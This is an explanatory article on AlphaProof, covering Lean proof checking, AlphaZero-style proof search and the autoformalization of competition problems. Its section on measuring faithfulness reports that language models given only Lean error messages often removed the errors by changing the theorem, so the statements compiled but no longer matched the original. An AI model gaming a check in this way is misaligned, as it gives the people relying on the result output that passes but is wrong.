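# AlphaProof: reinforcement learning in Lean and the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

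## Background: formal proof, reinforcement learning and the Olympiad

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which people write statements and proofs as code. It learned by reinforcement learning, attempting a very large number of problems and training on the proofs it found. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof and gave its result on the 2024 Olympiad problems. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, together scored 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal.

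AlphaProof combines two older lines of work. Formal mathematics provides a mechanical test of whether a proof is correct, and game-playing programs, above all AlphaZero, provide a way to improve through search and retraining. A language model that writes proofs in ordinary prose has far more human writing to learn from, but it can produce plausible steps that are wrong, which a person then has to catch. Lean catches such errors automatically, but people have written very little formal mathematics to train a model on.

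### Statements, proof states and tactics

A theorem statement in Lean names the objects involved, lists the assumptions about them and gives the conclusion. In Lean's logic, the statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof is code that produces something of that type. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, which computers do routinely.

Users seldom write that code directly. They build it with tactics, commands that act on a proof state. *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, defines a proof state as an ordered sequence of goals, each with the assumptions available for it. A tactic may replace a goal with subgoals, close it, or fail. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

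*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example, a proof that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k for natural numbers. The proof works backwards from the statement to be proved towards known facts. It starts with one goal, n + k ≤ m + k, and the assumption n ≤ m. A tactic for induction on k replaces this goal with two, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. The case k = 0 matches the assumption, so the tactic `exact` closes it using that assumption. For the step, a rewriting tactic applies a library theorem that m + 1 ≤ n + 1 holds exactly when m ≤ n. This removes the extra 1 from both sides and leaves a goal that matches the induction hypothesis, so `exact` closes it too.

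Most real proofs in Lean rely heavily on Mathlib, a library of formalized mathematics maintained by a community of volunteers. Any proof can use its theorems by name. Lample and colleagues put its size at 27,000 theorems in 2022.

AlphaProof's proofs use the same ingredients on harder material. In the supplement to their article, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, print a short one for Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad. The problem takes four real numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

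(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1.

For instance, when all four numbers are 1/4, the left side is 2.5 × 1/4 = 0.625. The Lean version declares four real numbers, names each condition so that a proof can refer to it, and ends with the inequality.

The awkward feature of the problem is that the variables appear as exponents. AlphaProof's proof gets rid of them at once with a Mathlib theorem, the weighted inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. This says that if some non-negative weights add up to 1, then the product of non-negative numbers, each raised to its weight, is at most their weighted average. The proof uses a, b, c and d both as the numbers and as the weights, which the condition a + b + c + d = 1 allows, and so obtains

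aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

The rest is ordinary algebra. The proof uses `nlinarith` for this, an automated tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that proves the goal. AlphaProof also gives the tactic the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a to work with. A human solver would have to write out why the remaining inequality holds, but here `nlinarith` finds the argument and the proof text doesn't show it.

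### What the checker guarantees

Tactics can contain bugs, and a neural network may suggest nonsensical ones, but tactics only assemble a proof object, which a small separate program called the kernel then checks. A faulty tactic therefore leads to an error message rather than a false theorem. This is useful for machine learning because a program can try any number of bad ideas and keep only what the kernel accepts.

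The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Lean's guidance on validating proofs says that the system can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Suppose that the person translating the 2020 problem forgot the ordering a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d. The statement would then be false (as d approaches 1, the left side approaches 4), so no search could find a proof. Suppose instead that they typed a + b + c + d = 0. Four positive numbers cannot add up to 0, so the assumptions would contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a trivial proof that has nothing to do with the Olympiad problem.

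In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) listed a 1961 Olympiad problem among those their prover solved, but added in a footnote that the formal version was much weaker than the original.

There are smaller gaps too. Lean lets an author assume a fact as an axiom or leave a hole in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, so a careful user has Lean list everything a proof assumes. The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean released a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one (Lean, 2026). For proofs in its high-suspicion category, which includes unreviewed AI-written proofs, the guidance on validation recommends comparing the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and checking the proof with several independently written kernels.

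### Reinforcement learning and AlphaZero

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for making decisions in sequence. In each state, an agent picks an action, and its environment returns a new state and perhaps a reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected total reward.

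AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in this way, without using any games played by people. Its neural network takes a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each possible move. The value estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs many simulations instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. Each simulation follows a path down the tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. It favours moves that the policy rates highly, which keeps the search narrow, and moves that have turned out well in earlier simulations. The network then estimates the value of the new position, so the program does not have to play the line out to the end. The program uses this estimate to update its running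 average for every move along the path.

After enough simulations, the share of simulations that went through each move forms a better policy than the network's own. If 600 of 800 simulations went through one move, that move gets a probability of 75%, whatever probability the network first gave it. AlphaZero plays many games against itself this way, then retrains the network to bring its policy closer to the search's choices and its value estimates closer to the game results. The next round of search starts from a better network and so produces better training data.

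### Where theorem proving differs from a board game

Much of this carries over to Lean. The proof state corresponds to the board position, a tactic to a move, and a finished proof to a win that a machine can verify. Polu and Sutskever (2020) noted this similarity in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* and called Go "a miniature formal system". But copying AlphaZero directly would cause several problems.

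A program searching for proofs in Lean cannot list every possible move as a chess program can, because a tactic may contain any mathematical expression, such as a number that satisfies an equation, an auxiliary lemma, or the cubes that AlphaProof passed to `nlinarith`. Usually, a language model writes candidate tactics instead. But Lample and colleagues point out that if every candidate fails, the search gains no information about where to look for a better one.

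Bad moves are also more harmful in proof search than in games. A weak move in chess seldom loses the game by itself, and the program still learns something from exploring it. A tactic can turn a true goal into unprovable subgoals, and the search may use much of its computation on them before giving up. When a tactic produces several subgoals, a proof needs all of them, whereas a game program can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies.

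The lack of an opponent matters most for training. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises as the learner improves. A statement to be proved has a fixed difficulty, and the prover learns nothing from one so hard that every attempt fails and little from an easy one. Polu and colleagues concluded that the main benefit of self-play is the curriculum it provides, and that a large set of statements of varied difficulty could take its place. The statements don't need to come with proofs, since the prover has to find those itself.

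### Earlier learned provers

Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, applied tree search with a learned policy and value to general mathematics. They worked in first-order logic, a more restricted language than Lean's, in which a prover has a finite list of inferences to choose from at each point. They used a conventional statistical learner with hand-designed features, because deep networks offered no clear advantage on this data. On a set of 2,003 problems, with a limit of 200,000 inferences each, a standard prover of the same family solved 876, and tree search without learning solved 770. After twenty rounds of proving and retraining, the system solved 1,235. With only the policy learned, it solved 1,087 in its best round, and with only the value learned it solved 856, so combining the two clearly helped.

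Polu and Sutskever then applied language models to theorem proving with a prover called GPT-f. They used Metamath, a formal system whose only operation is substitution, which makes it easy to see why a prover needs to invent expressions. Proving 3 + 2 = 5 from the definitions of 4 and 5 requires the intermediate expression 4 + 1, which appears nowhere in the goal. A language model can generate it directly. GPT-f proved 56.22% of a held-out set of theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. The 56.22% includes the gain from repeatedly training a value function, which estimates how promising a goal is, on the prover's own output.

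Polu, Han and colleagues moved the approach to Lean and made the retraining systematic, calling the method expert iteration. The prover attempts every statement in a collection, and the successful proofs go into the training set. A fresh copy of the model then trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. Over nine rounds on about 25,000 Mathlib statements, the share with a proof rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. A more informative test used artificial inequalities of graded difficulty. At the hardest level, expert iteration solved six problems without having seen any proof of that difficulty, while the same model without retraining solved none, however many attempts it made.

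The paper acknowledged that its models were far from Olympiad standard and could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps. The prover solved only 100 of the 327 competition-style exercises that the team had formalized by hand. The paper took this as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. It suggested that continued improvement might mainly require more formal statements, perhaps produced by machine translation from ordinary mathematical language.

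Lample and colleagues, at Meta, came closer to AlphaZero with HyperTree Proof Search. It tracks all the subgoals that a partial proof still needs, and the model trains continuously during the search instead of in separate rounds. On the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of formalized competition problems, it solved 41% with 64 attempts per problem, against 36.6% for the expert-iteration model, and took less computing time to train. In one comparison on Metamath theorems, training on finished proofs worked much better than training on the search's preferences along the way. The model proved 68.6% of the theorems when they trained the policy only on the shortest proof found for each theorem, against 51.6% when they trained it on every well-explored goal in the search, much as AlphaZero does.

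### The Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest, first held in 1959, to which countries send teams of students who have not yet started university. Many contestants train for years. The exam has six problems from four areas: algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Contestants get three problems in each of two 4.5-hour sessions. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

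Olympiad problems require little advanced theory. They are hard because the contestant has to find an idea that the statement does not suggest, and because the problems are new each year, so remembered solutions seldom help. Graders award seven points for a complete proof and can give some of them for substantial progress, but an answer alone earns little. Lean's kernel has no partial credit, so a proof with even one gap does not count. Contestants receive the problems in a language they can read, whereas AlphaProof needed them in Lean, and people translated the 2024 problems by hand.

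## Autoformalization: turning competition problems into Lean statements

AlphaProof's training needed millions of formal problems, but people had written only a small fraction of that number in Lean. In *DeepMind's latest* (Krywko, 2025), Thomas Hubert, AlphaProof's lead author, calls this shortage the major difficulty of working with formal languages. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof learned from about 300,000 steps of human proof, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person chose there. These steps came from Mathlib, which contains mostly general theorems rather than contest problems.

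Formalizing old contest problems by hand would not have filled the gap. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, counts only 392 past Olympiad problems. His count appears in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a public discussion among Lean users that a member of the AlphaProof team started.

Problems in ordinary language are much easier to find than problems written in Lean. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to translate problem statements into Lean, a task known as autoformalization. This formalizer did not need to translate solutions, because the prover searched for proofs.

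The 2024 announcement put the number of informal problems at around one million. Reports of the number of formal statements differ. On 27 July 2024, Andy Jiang, a participant in Wieser's discussion, spoke of 100 million. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release of 13 November about the published article, gives 80 million. Neither source explains the difference, but the later figure is safer to use because it accompanies the finished research. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained their own translators for an open-source prover and produced 1.64 million statements, about a fiftieth of the 80 million.

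The one million problems yielded 80 million statements, an average of 80 per problem. According to Jiang, Stanislas Polu, who had worked on the earlier expert-iteration prover, suspected that most of the extra statements were intermediate goals from written solutions. Jason Rute gave a simpler explanation in October 2024, after watching a talk by David Silver of Google DeepMind: the team formalized each problem in many ways. Repeated attempts make a correct formalization more likely. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being correct, ten attempts would include at least one correct version 97% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same problem.

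### Compiling and being faithful

A Lean statement compiles if the names in it exist and the types of its expressions fit together. The translator puts `sorry` where the proof would go, so there is no proof to check yet. A translation is faithful if it makes the same mathematical claim as the original, with the same objects, assumptions and conclusion. The wording can differ, so a problem can have several faithful translations. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that a translation that changes the claim is unfaithful even if it can be proved in Lean.

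For example, take the following problem: for non-negative whole numbers a, b and c, prove that

a³ + b³ + c³ − 3abc ≥ 0.

An obvious translation of a³ + b³ + c³ − 3abc ≥ 0 into Lean declares a, b and c as natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include no negative ones, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. The left side is therefore a natural number whatever a, b and c are, and every natural number is at least 0. The statement compiles, and a single library fact proves it without any work on the inequality. Writing the inequality as 3abc ≤ a³ + b³ + c³, which is equivalent on paper, would keep the original problem intact.

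The same convention can also make a true statement false. The identity (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b² holds for all integers. With Lean's natural numbers, if a = 1 and b = 2, the left side is 0 but the right side is 4, because 1 − 4 is 0 and adding 4 gives 4.

Mathlib has other conventions of this kind, because a function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example from algebra. In the original statement, a non-empty set of real n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The statement implicitly assumes that the matrices are invertible, but the translation omitted this condition. Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every assumption in the translation but does not contain the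 identity.

When a problem is to find an answer, the translator must also decide what answer to put in the Lean statement, so that there is a claim to prove. In Problem A1 of the 2000 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, positive numbers x₀, x₁, x₂, … add up to a given positive number A, and the task is to find what values the sum of their squares can take. In the formal version that Hubert and colleagues print, the claim is that the set of possible values equals the open interval from 0 to A². Putting in the wrong interval would make the statement false, and repeating the description of the set as the "answer" would make it trivial.

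This statement must also account for Mathlib's convention that an infinite sum has the value 0 if it does not converge. The condition A > 0 rules out such sums, and AlphaProof's proof uses this fact near the beginning.

### Why a wrong translation can still be a useful problem

The formalizer made mistakes, but the team trained on its output anyway. Hubert told Krywko that there are many ways to use approximate translations. AlphaProof's training statements came with no answer key. The prover worked on each statement as written, and Lean's kernel accepted only a proof of that statement, so a proof was correct even if the statement was a mistranslation. If a model had learned from pairs of problems and answers instead, a mistranslated problem paired with the original answer would have taught it something wrong.

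False statements were also useful, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. According to Rute's summary of Silver's talk, the team was happy with a translation whether it was true or false, because either way it was a valid problem. Many mistranslations also stay close to the original. If the translator drops a condition from an inequality, the result is usually another inequality about the same expressions, which may be easier or false.

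This shows that the prover does not learn false mathematics from bad translations, but it is less certain whether it learns anything useful. From the natural-number version of the inequality above, it learns only that natural numbers are not negative. From the false identity, it learns to try small numbers, which is a real but narrow skill. When a problem's assumptions contradict each other, the prover is rewarded for finding the contradiction, but the assumptions of a properly stated contest problem are consistent.

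This waste matters less because there were so many statements. Even if three quarters of the 80 million were worthless, 20 million would remain. The training settings that Hubert and colleagues list also kept the prover from returning often to problems it had settled. Statements classed as interesting had a weight of 1, undecided ones 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001 and disproved ones 0. The prover therefore spent little computation on obviously trivial or false statements after the first few attempts, but it could keep spending computation on bad statements that it could neither prove nor refute.

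Errors that fall mainly on one kind of problem are a more serious concern, because adding more statements does not remove them. Combinatorics is a likely case, since its problems often describe games, boards or procedures that a translator has to build from more basic objects. Myers warned that Problem 5 of 2024, one of the two combinatorics problems, was easy to state wrongly unless one formalized a solution at the same time. If the formalizer often failed on such problems, the prover would have trained on many combinatorial statements but few real combinatorics problems. That might have contributed to AlphaProof's weakness in the subject, although the difficulty of the proofs could also explain it.

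The tolerance for errors ends when somebody wants a particular problem solved, which is why people translated the 2024 contest problems by hand.

### Measuring faithfulness

The AlphaProof team's own test for the formalizer consists of fifty Olympiad and fifty Putnam problems. The supplement lists them but gives no success rate. The Olympiad problems come from the even-numbered years between 2000 and 2022. Almost all the problems the team left out from those years are geometry, which AlphaGeometry 2 handled in the contest. The test problems are well known, so they, or even Lean versions of them, may have been in a model's training data. A score on them would therefore be weaker evidence of how well the model formalizes new problems.

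Any such test needs a way to judge faithfulness, because a translation can compile without being faithful. Researchers can ask mathematicians, compare the translation with a trusted Lean version, or ask another language model. They can also try to prove in Lean that the translation and a trusted statement imply each other, but a failed attempt does not show that the two differ. *MechAlign* (2026) describes several collections for testing these methods. One, ProofNetVerif, has 3,752 annotated examples, and another has 200 compiling translations of graduate-level statements and definitions, labelled for whether they match the original.

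Zhang and colleagues combined several of these methods. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra, and had eight systems translate them. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. To check this rule, three people graded 59 translations by another system without seeing the models' grades. The rule agreed with the majority of them on 54. It accepted 46 translations, of which the majority rejected two, and rejected 13, of which the majority accepted three.

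They later tested the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. The results for four set-ups follow.

| System | Compiled | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting and Lean feedback | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Models built specifically for translating into Lean did worse than GPT-5.2 alone, with between 10.1% and 13.8% of their translations judged faithful. For two models built mainly to write proofs, the rates were 4.6% and 6.2%. These two often started proving the theorem when they were instructed only to state it.

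The second row of the table shows that a translation can compile and still be wrong. GPT-5.2 with tools produced 198 translations that compiled, but human reviewers found that 54 of them, more than a quarter, did not match the meaning of the textbook statement. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 only Lean's error messages. The number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number judged faithful rose from 45 to 127. But a model can also get rid of an error message by changing the theorem, and the number of translations that compiled but were judged unfaithful rose from 9 to 76.

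One of the confirmed errors concerns a theorem about when an analytic (complex-differentiable) function g has a logarithm on a region of the plane. The theorem requires that g is never zero on the region and that g sends every loop there to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version of the second condition never used the loop, so it was always true. The Lean statement was therefore equivalent to saying that every analytic function without zeros on a region has a logarithm there, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane with zero removed.

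For the two newest models, the 83.3% probably understates their accuracy. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of their compiling translations. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review these rejections with access to Lean, and the reviewers found translation errors in only four. They attributed the other fifty rejections to mistakes by the judge, defects in the textbook statements, or both. In nine cases, a Lean proof showed that two translations with different verdicts were equivalent, which does not depend on any reviewer's opinion.

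Some caution is still needed because Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, and the review had missed about one error in six on an earlier set with human labels. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

As translators improve, a fixed judge becomes less useful for finding their errors. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of good translations that the judge rejects, and m the share of bad ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

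e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose the judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of all translations are wrong, 79% of those it rejects are really wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that figure falls to 8%. Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too, since in the check on 59 translations, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases.

### From textbook statements to research papers

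Research mathematics is harder to translate, partly because Mathlib lacks many of the concepts. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) tested systems that translate a theorem together with its proof, on 771 cases with no public Lean version. Systems had four attempts per case and were scored on semantic correctness, meaning whether the translation keeps the intended meaning. A specially trained open model scored 36.7%, up from 15.7% for its base model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 41.9% to 79.8% when it used AIProver as an add-on, and OpenAI's Codex rose from 34.1% to 62.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for textbook statements, where the systems did not have to supply proofs.

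Some mathematicians already find autoformalization easy. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes working with collaborators to formalize a major theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines of Lean. Six months earlier, Armstrong had not expected to be formalizing research articles by the end of the year.

At that length, checking that the Lean statement still matches the original theorem needs its own step. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) assign this check to a separate AI agent, which compares the two versions before other agents start on the proof. The checking agent can report a mismatch but cannot edit the statement. Their system formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers.

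Google DeepMind now applies autoformalization to whole papers. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* reported in December 2026 that DeepMind's Formal Papers project covers thousands of papers in 42 repositories, and that people still need to review the results. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before trusting it. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run those tests on many of them.

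## Proof search as a tree of goals

Once a problem is stated in Lean, AlphaProof must find tactics that close every goal. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. A tree search uses those estimates to choose which unfinished proof to extend next.

### The prover network

The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models. It has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues. An encoder of 18 blocks reads the proof state, and a decoder of 24 blocks writes a tactic one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This design suits proof search because the encoder can read a proof state once and the decoder can then write several tactics from the encoder's output. AlphaProof writes six in parallel.

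The Meta prover of Lample and colleagues had a fifth as many parameters as AlphaProof, with 12 layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. They had found that the prover wrote tactics faster with a smaller decoder and proved just as much. AlphaProof's designers instead made the decoder larger than the encoder.

The network's other output is the value. In chess the value predicts who will win, but what it should predict in a proof is less obvious. When Andy Jiang asked about this in the discussion that Wieser started, Jason Rute listed several possibilities, including the probability that the prover will finish the proof and the number of steps it still needs. Lample and colleagues chose the probability. Jiang objected that close to the end of a proof, almost any sensible tactic leaves the probability near 1, so the value no longer shows which tactic makes progress.

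AlphaProof appears to count steps. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. Its reward for a finished proof is minus the depth of the proof tree, so the value of a proof state is minus the number of tactics still to come on the longest branch. A state that needs two more tactics therefore scores better than one that needs five, even if the prover is certain to finish both. (The rest of this section drops the minus sign and speaks of tactics remaining.)

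AlphaProof's network uses 64 bins for this count instead of outputting a single number. A network of this type assigns a probability to each bin. Kripner and Straka's prover then takes the weighted average. If half the probability is on 4 remaining tactics and half on 10, the estimate is 7.

### One simulation, step by step

A search consists of many simulations, each of which adds a little to the tree. At the start, the tree contains only the theorem. One simulation then goes as follows:

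1. The search starts at the theorem and follows tactics that it has already tried, choosing the one with the best score at each proof state. It stops at a state that the network has not yet read.
2. The network reads this state and writes six tactics.
3. Lean runs each tactic. The search discards those that produce an error and adds the results of the others to the tree.
4. The network estimates how many tactics the state still needs. If a tactic has closed the last goal, no estimate is necessary, because the remaining number is 0.
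5. The search goes back up the path, adding one for each tactic, and updates the average estimate and the visit count at each state.

Suppose a simulation follows two tactics from the theorem and reaches a state where the network estimates that 5 more tactics are needed. The state before the second tactic receives an estimate of 6, and the theorem receives 7. The search averages these with the estimates from earlier simulations.

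When the network suggests six tactics for a goal, usually fewer than six are useful choices. In one of Kripner and Straka's runs, duplicate tactics reduced the choices at 32% of nodes. The search also discarded 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal already on the path. Forcing more variety in the first token of each tactic raised the share of validation problems solved by 2 percentage points when the search had only 16 simulations.

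A chess program searches, plays a move and then searches again from the new position. A prover runs one search for the whole theorem, so it can still go back and try a different first tactic after thousands of simulations.

A completed tree still needs a final check. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that a tactic can postpone part of its work, so the search may mark a theorem as solved too early. Their prover, *REAP*, which is also open and modelled on AlphaProof, replays the chosen tactics from the beginning and has Lean check the complete proof. Kripner and Straka found that their interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they recheck every proof as a separate piece of Lean code.

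### Nodes where every subgoal counts

An ordinary node of the tree is an OR node, where the prover has one goal and several tactics to choose from, only one of which has to work. When a tactic such as induction replaces a goal with several, the search adds an AND node, which counts as solved only when all the goals below it are solved.

Separating the goals saves a lot of work. Suppose a tactic leaves two goals and the prover has five ideas for each. If it treats the two goals as one state, it may have to go through 25 combinations, because every new idea for the first goal means starting again on the second. If it searches the goals separately, it has only ten ideas to try. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for splitting Lean proofs in this way, uses the example of a theorem about the product of two natural numbers. A case split on both numbers leaves four goals, which the network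 has to assess together if they are not separated.

The search cannot always separate the goals a tactic produces. To prove a ≤ c, a tactic may replace this goal with a ≤ m and m ≤ c, for some number m to be chosen later. The choice of m that makes the first goal easy may make the second one false. Kripner and Straka's prover keeps such goals together until a tactic has fixed m, and then splits them.

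At an AND node, the search must also choose which subgoals to work on. In each simulation, Lample and colleagues' search enters all of them, while Wang and colleagues' search enters one, skipping subgoals it has already solved and favouring those that look hardest. AlphaProof probably does something similar to Wang and colleagues' search, because its supplement lists a multiplier of 64 for the policy's weight at AND nodes, which would have little purpose if every simulation entered every subgoal.

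### Why 3 and 7 make 7

When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the AND node passes up the estimate for the hardest one. If one subgoal needs 3 more tactics and the other needs 7, the node passes up 7, and adding the splitting tactic gives the goal above an estimate of 8, even though the finished proof will contain all 10 of the subgoals' tactics. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser of the AlphaProof team, describes this rule, and Wang and colleagues use it too.

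Basing the value on the harder subgoal alone makes sense because the value has to guide a search, and the work of finding a proof usually grows much faster than the proof's length. Suppose each extra tactic doubles the work. Subgoals needing 3 and 7 tactics then take 2³ = 8 and 2⁷ = 128 units of work, or 136 together, while a single goal needing 10 tactics takes 1,024. The pair is therefore much closer in difficulty to a 7-tactic goal than to a 10-tactic one.

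The rule favours tactics that break a problem into parts. The split into subgoals needing 3 and 7 tactics gives a proof with 11 tactics in total, but its longest branch has only 8. Another tactic that leaves one goal needing 9 gives a proof with 10 tactics, all on one branch, so the search prefers the split. An even split, into two subgoals needing 5 tactics each, would be better still, because it would shorten the longest branch to 6 with the same total of 11.

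It also directs effort to the harder subgoal. Shortening the easy subgoal from 3 tactics to 1 does not change the value of the split, but shortening the hard one from 7 to 5 improves it by 2.

The rule's main weakness is that its value does not depend on the number of subgoals. A tactic that leaves ten goals, each estimated to need 7 tactics, gets the same value as a tactic that leaves one such goal, although any of the ten may turn out to be impossible. Lample and colleagues account for this risk by multiplying the subgoals' values, which in their method are probabilities, so ten goals with a 90% chance each have a joint chance of about 35%. This treats the chances as independent, an assumption they made for simplicity.

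*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds the subgoals' costs instead, so subgoals that cost 3 and 7 cost 10 together. Its search is designed to minimize the money spent on a language model, and every subgoal adds to that total.

A proof with fewer tactics may take just as much computation, because one tactic can do very little or a great deal. AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 Olympiad inequality, for example, has just two. Wang and colleagues found that their prover used fewer but longer tactics as training progressed. On 151 problems that all three versions they compared could solve, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, but the typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run.

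### Choosing which tactic to follow

At each OR node, the search has to weigh tactics that have done well so far against tactics that it has hardly tried. AlphaZero gives each move a score and follows the highest:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

c(s) = c_init + log[(1 + N(s) + c_base) / c_base]

Here s is the position and a is the move. Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that followed the move, and P(s, a) is the policy's probability for it. N(s) is the total number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number that followed this move. The second part of the score is large for a move with few visits and shrinks each time the search tries that move.

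For AlphaProof, the supplement gives c_base = 3200 and c_init = 0.001. It lists constants without the formulas that use them, so what follows assumes that AlphaProof uses the formula as Wang and colleagues give it for their prover. If t tactics remain after the current one, they set its value Q to 0.99ᵗ, which lies between 0 and 1. The supplement also lists the constant 0.99. A tactic that finishes the proof has Q = 1, one that leaves 7 tactics has 0.93, and one that leaves 10 has 0.90.

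With these constants, the search explores very little at first and much more later. The factor c is 0.0016 at the first visit, 0.032 after 100 visits and 0.69 after 3,200. For example, the policy might give equal weight to two tactics, the first with an estimated 7 more tactics needed to finish the proof and the second with 10. After 100 visits, 90 of them to the first, their scores are 0.934 and 0.919, so the search stays with the first. If the visits were still split nine to one after 3,200, the scores would be 0.939 and 0.966, and the search would go back to the second. This is useful when the estimates are wrong, because a tactic that looks three steps worse may be the only one that leads to a proof.

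The policy's probabilities matter less here than in chess. The supplement lists a "prior temperature" of 200. In Wang and colleagues' version, this means raising each tactic's probability to the power 1/200. A tactic with a millionth of another's probability still gets 93% of the other's weight. Without this adjustment, the search would hardly ever visit long tactics, because the probability of a text falls with every token. If AlphaProof uses its temperature in the same way, the policy affects the search mainly through the tactics it generates.

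The search also applies a constant penalty of 32 to the value of unvisited children, which presumably makes it slower to leave a promising line for an untested one. Wang and colleagues instead set Q to zero for unvisited tactics.

### Writing more tactics at busy nodes

The search fails if the right tactic is not among the six it samples, however well it chooses among them. If the network generated the necessary tactic 5% of the time, six samples would miss it in 74% of cases and 24 samples in 29%. Sampling 24 tactics at every state would waste most of the computation on states that do not lead to a proof.

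The usual solution is to write more tactics only at nodes that the search visits often. The network writes a new batch whenever

M(s) ≤ C · N(s)^α,

where M(s) is the number of batches it has already written at the node and N(s) is the number of visits. Kripner and Straka connect the need for this directly to the single search per theorem: since a prover never moves on from its first node, it must be able to add new ideas there. *Aristotle* (2025), a later prover of Olympiad standard, also widens its choice of tactics gradually.

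AlphaProof uses C = 0.01, α = 0.6 and batches of six tactics. Under the rule as Wang and colleagues state it, a node gets its second batch after about 2,150 visits, its third after 6,840 and its fourth after 13,440. The longest searches in AlphaProof's main training had 16,000 simulations, so even the theorem would get no more than 24 tactics, and most nodes would get only their first six. Wang and colleagues set C to 0.05, so their second batch comes after about 150 visits.

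### Tree search or whole proofs?

A simpler alternative to tree search is to have a language model write complete proofs, check them in Lean, and train the model on the proofs that pass. In a post that Jiang copied into Wieser's discussion in July 2024, Stanislas Polu described trying hard to get a benefit from AlphaZero's kind of tree search without ever being convinced that it was better than sampling proofs and retraining. Polu suspected that the simpler method would have worked for AlphaProof too, but allowed that tree search might be a better way to teach a model preferences, such as for shorter proofs.

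Rute replied that AlphaZero's method is both a way of searching and a way of learning, and that the two should be judged separately. Rute wasn't sure it was the best way to search, but said that as a way of learning it worked well with tree search and was much faster than expert iteration, as Lample and colleagues had shown.

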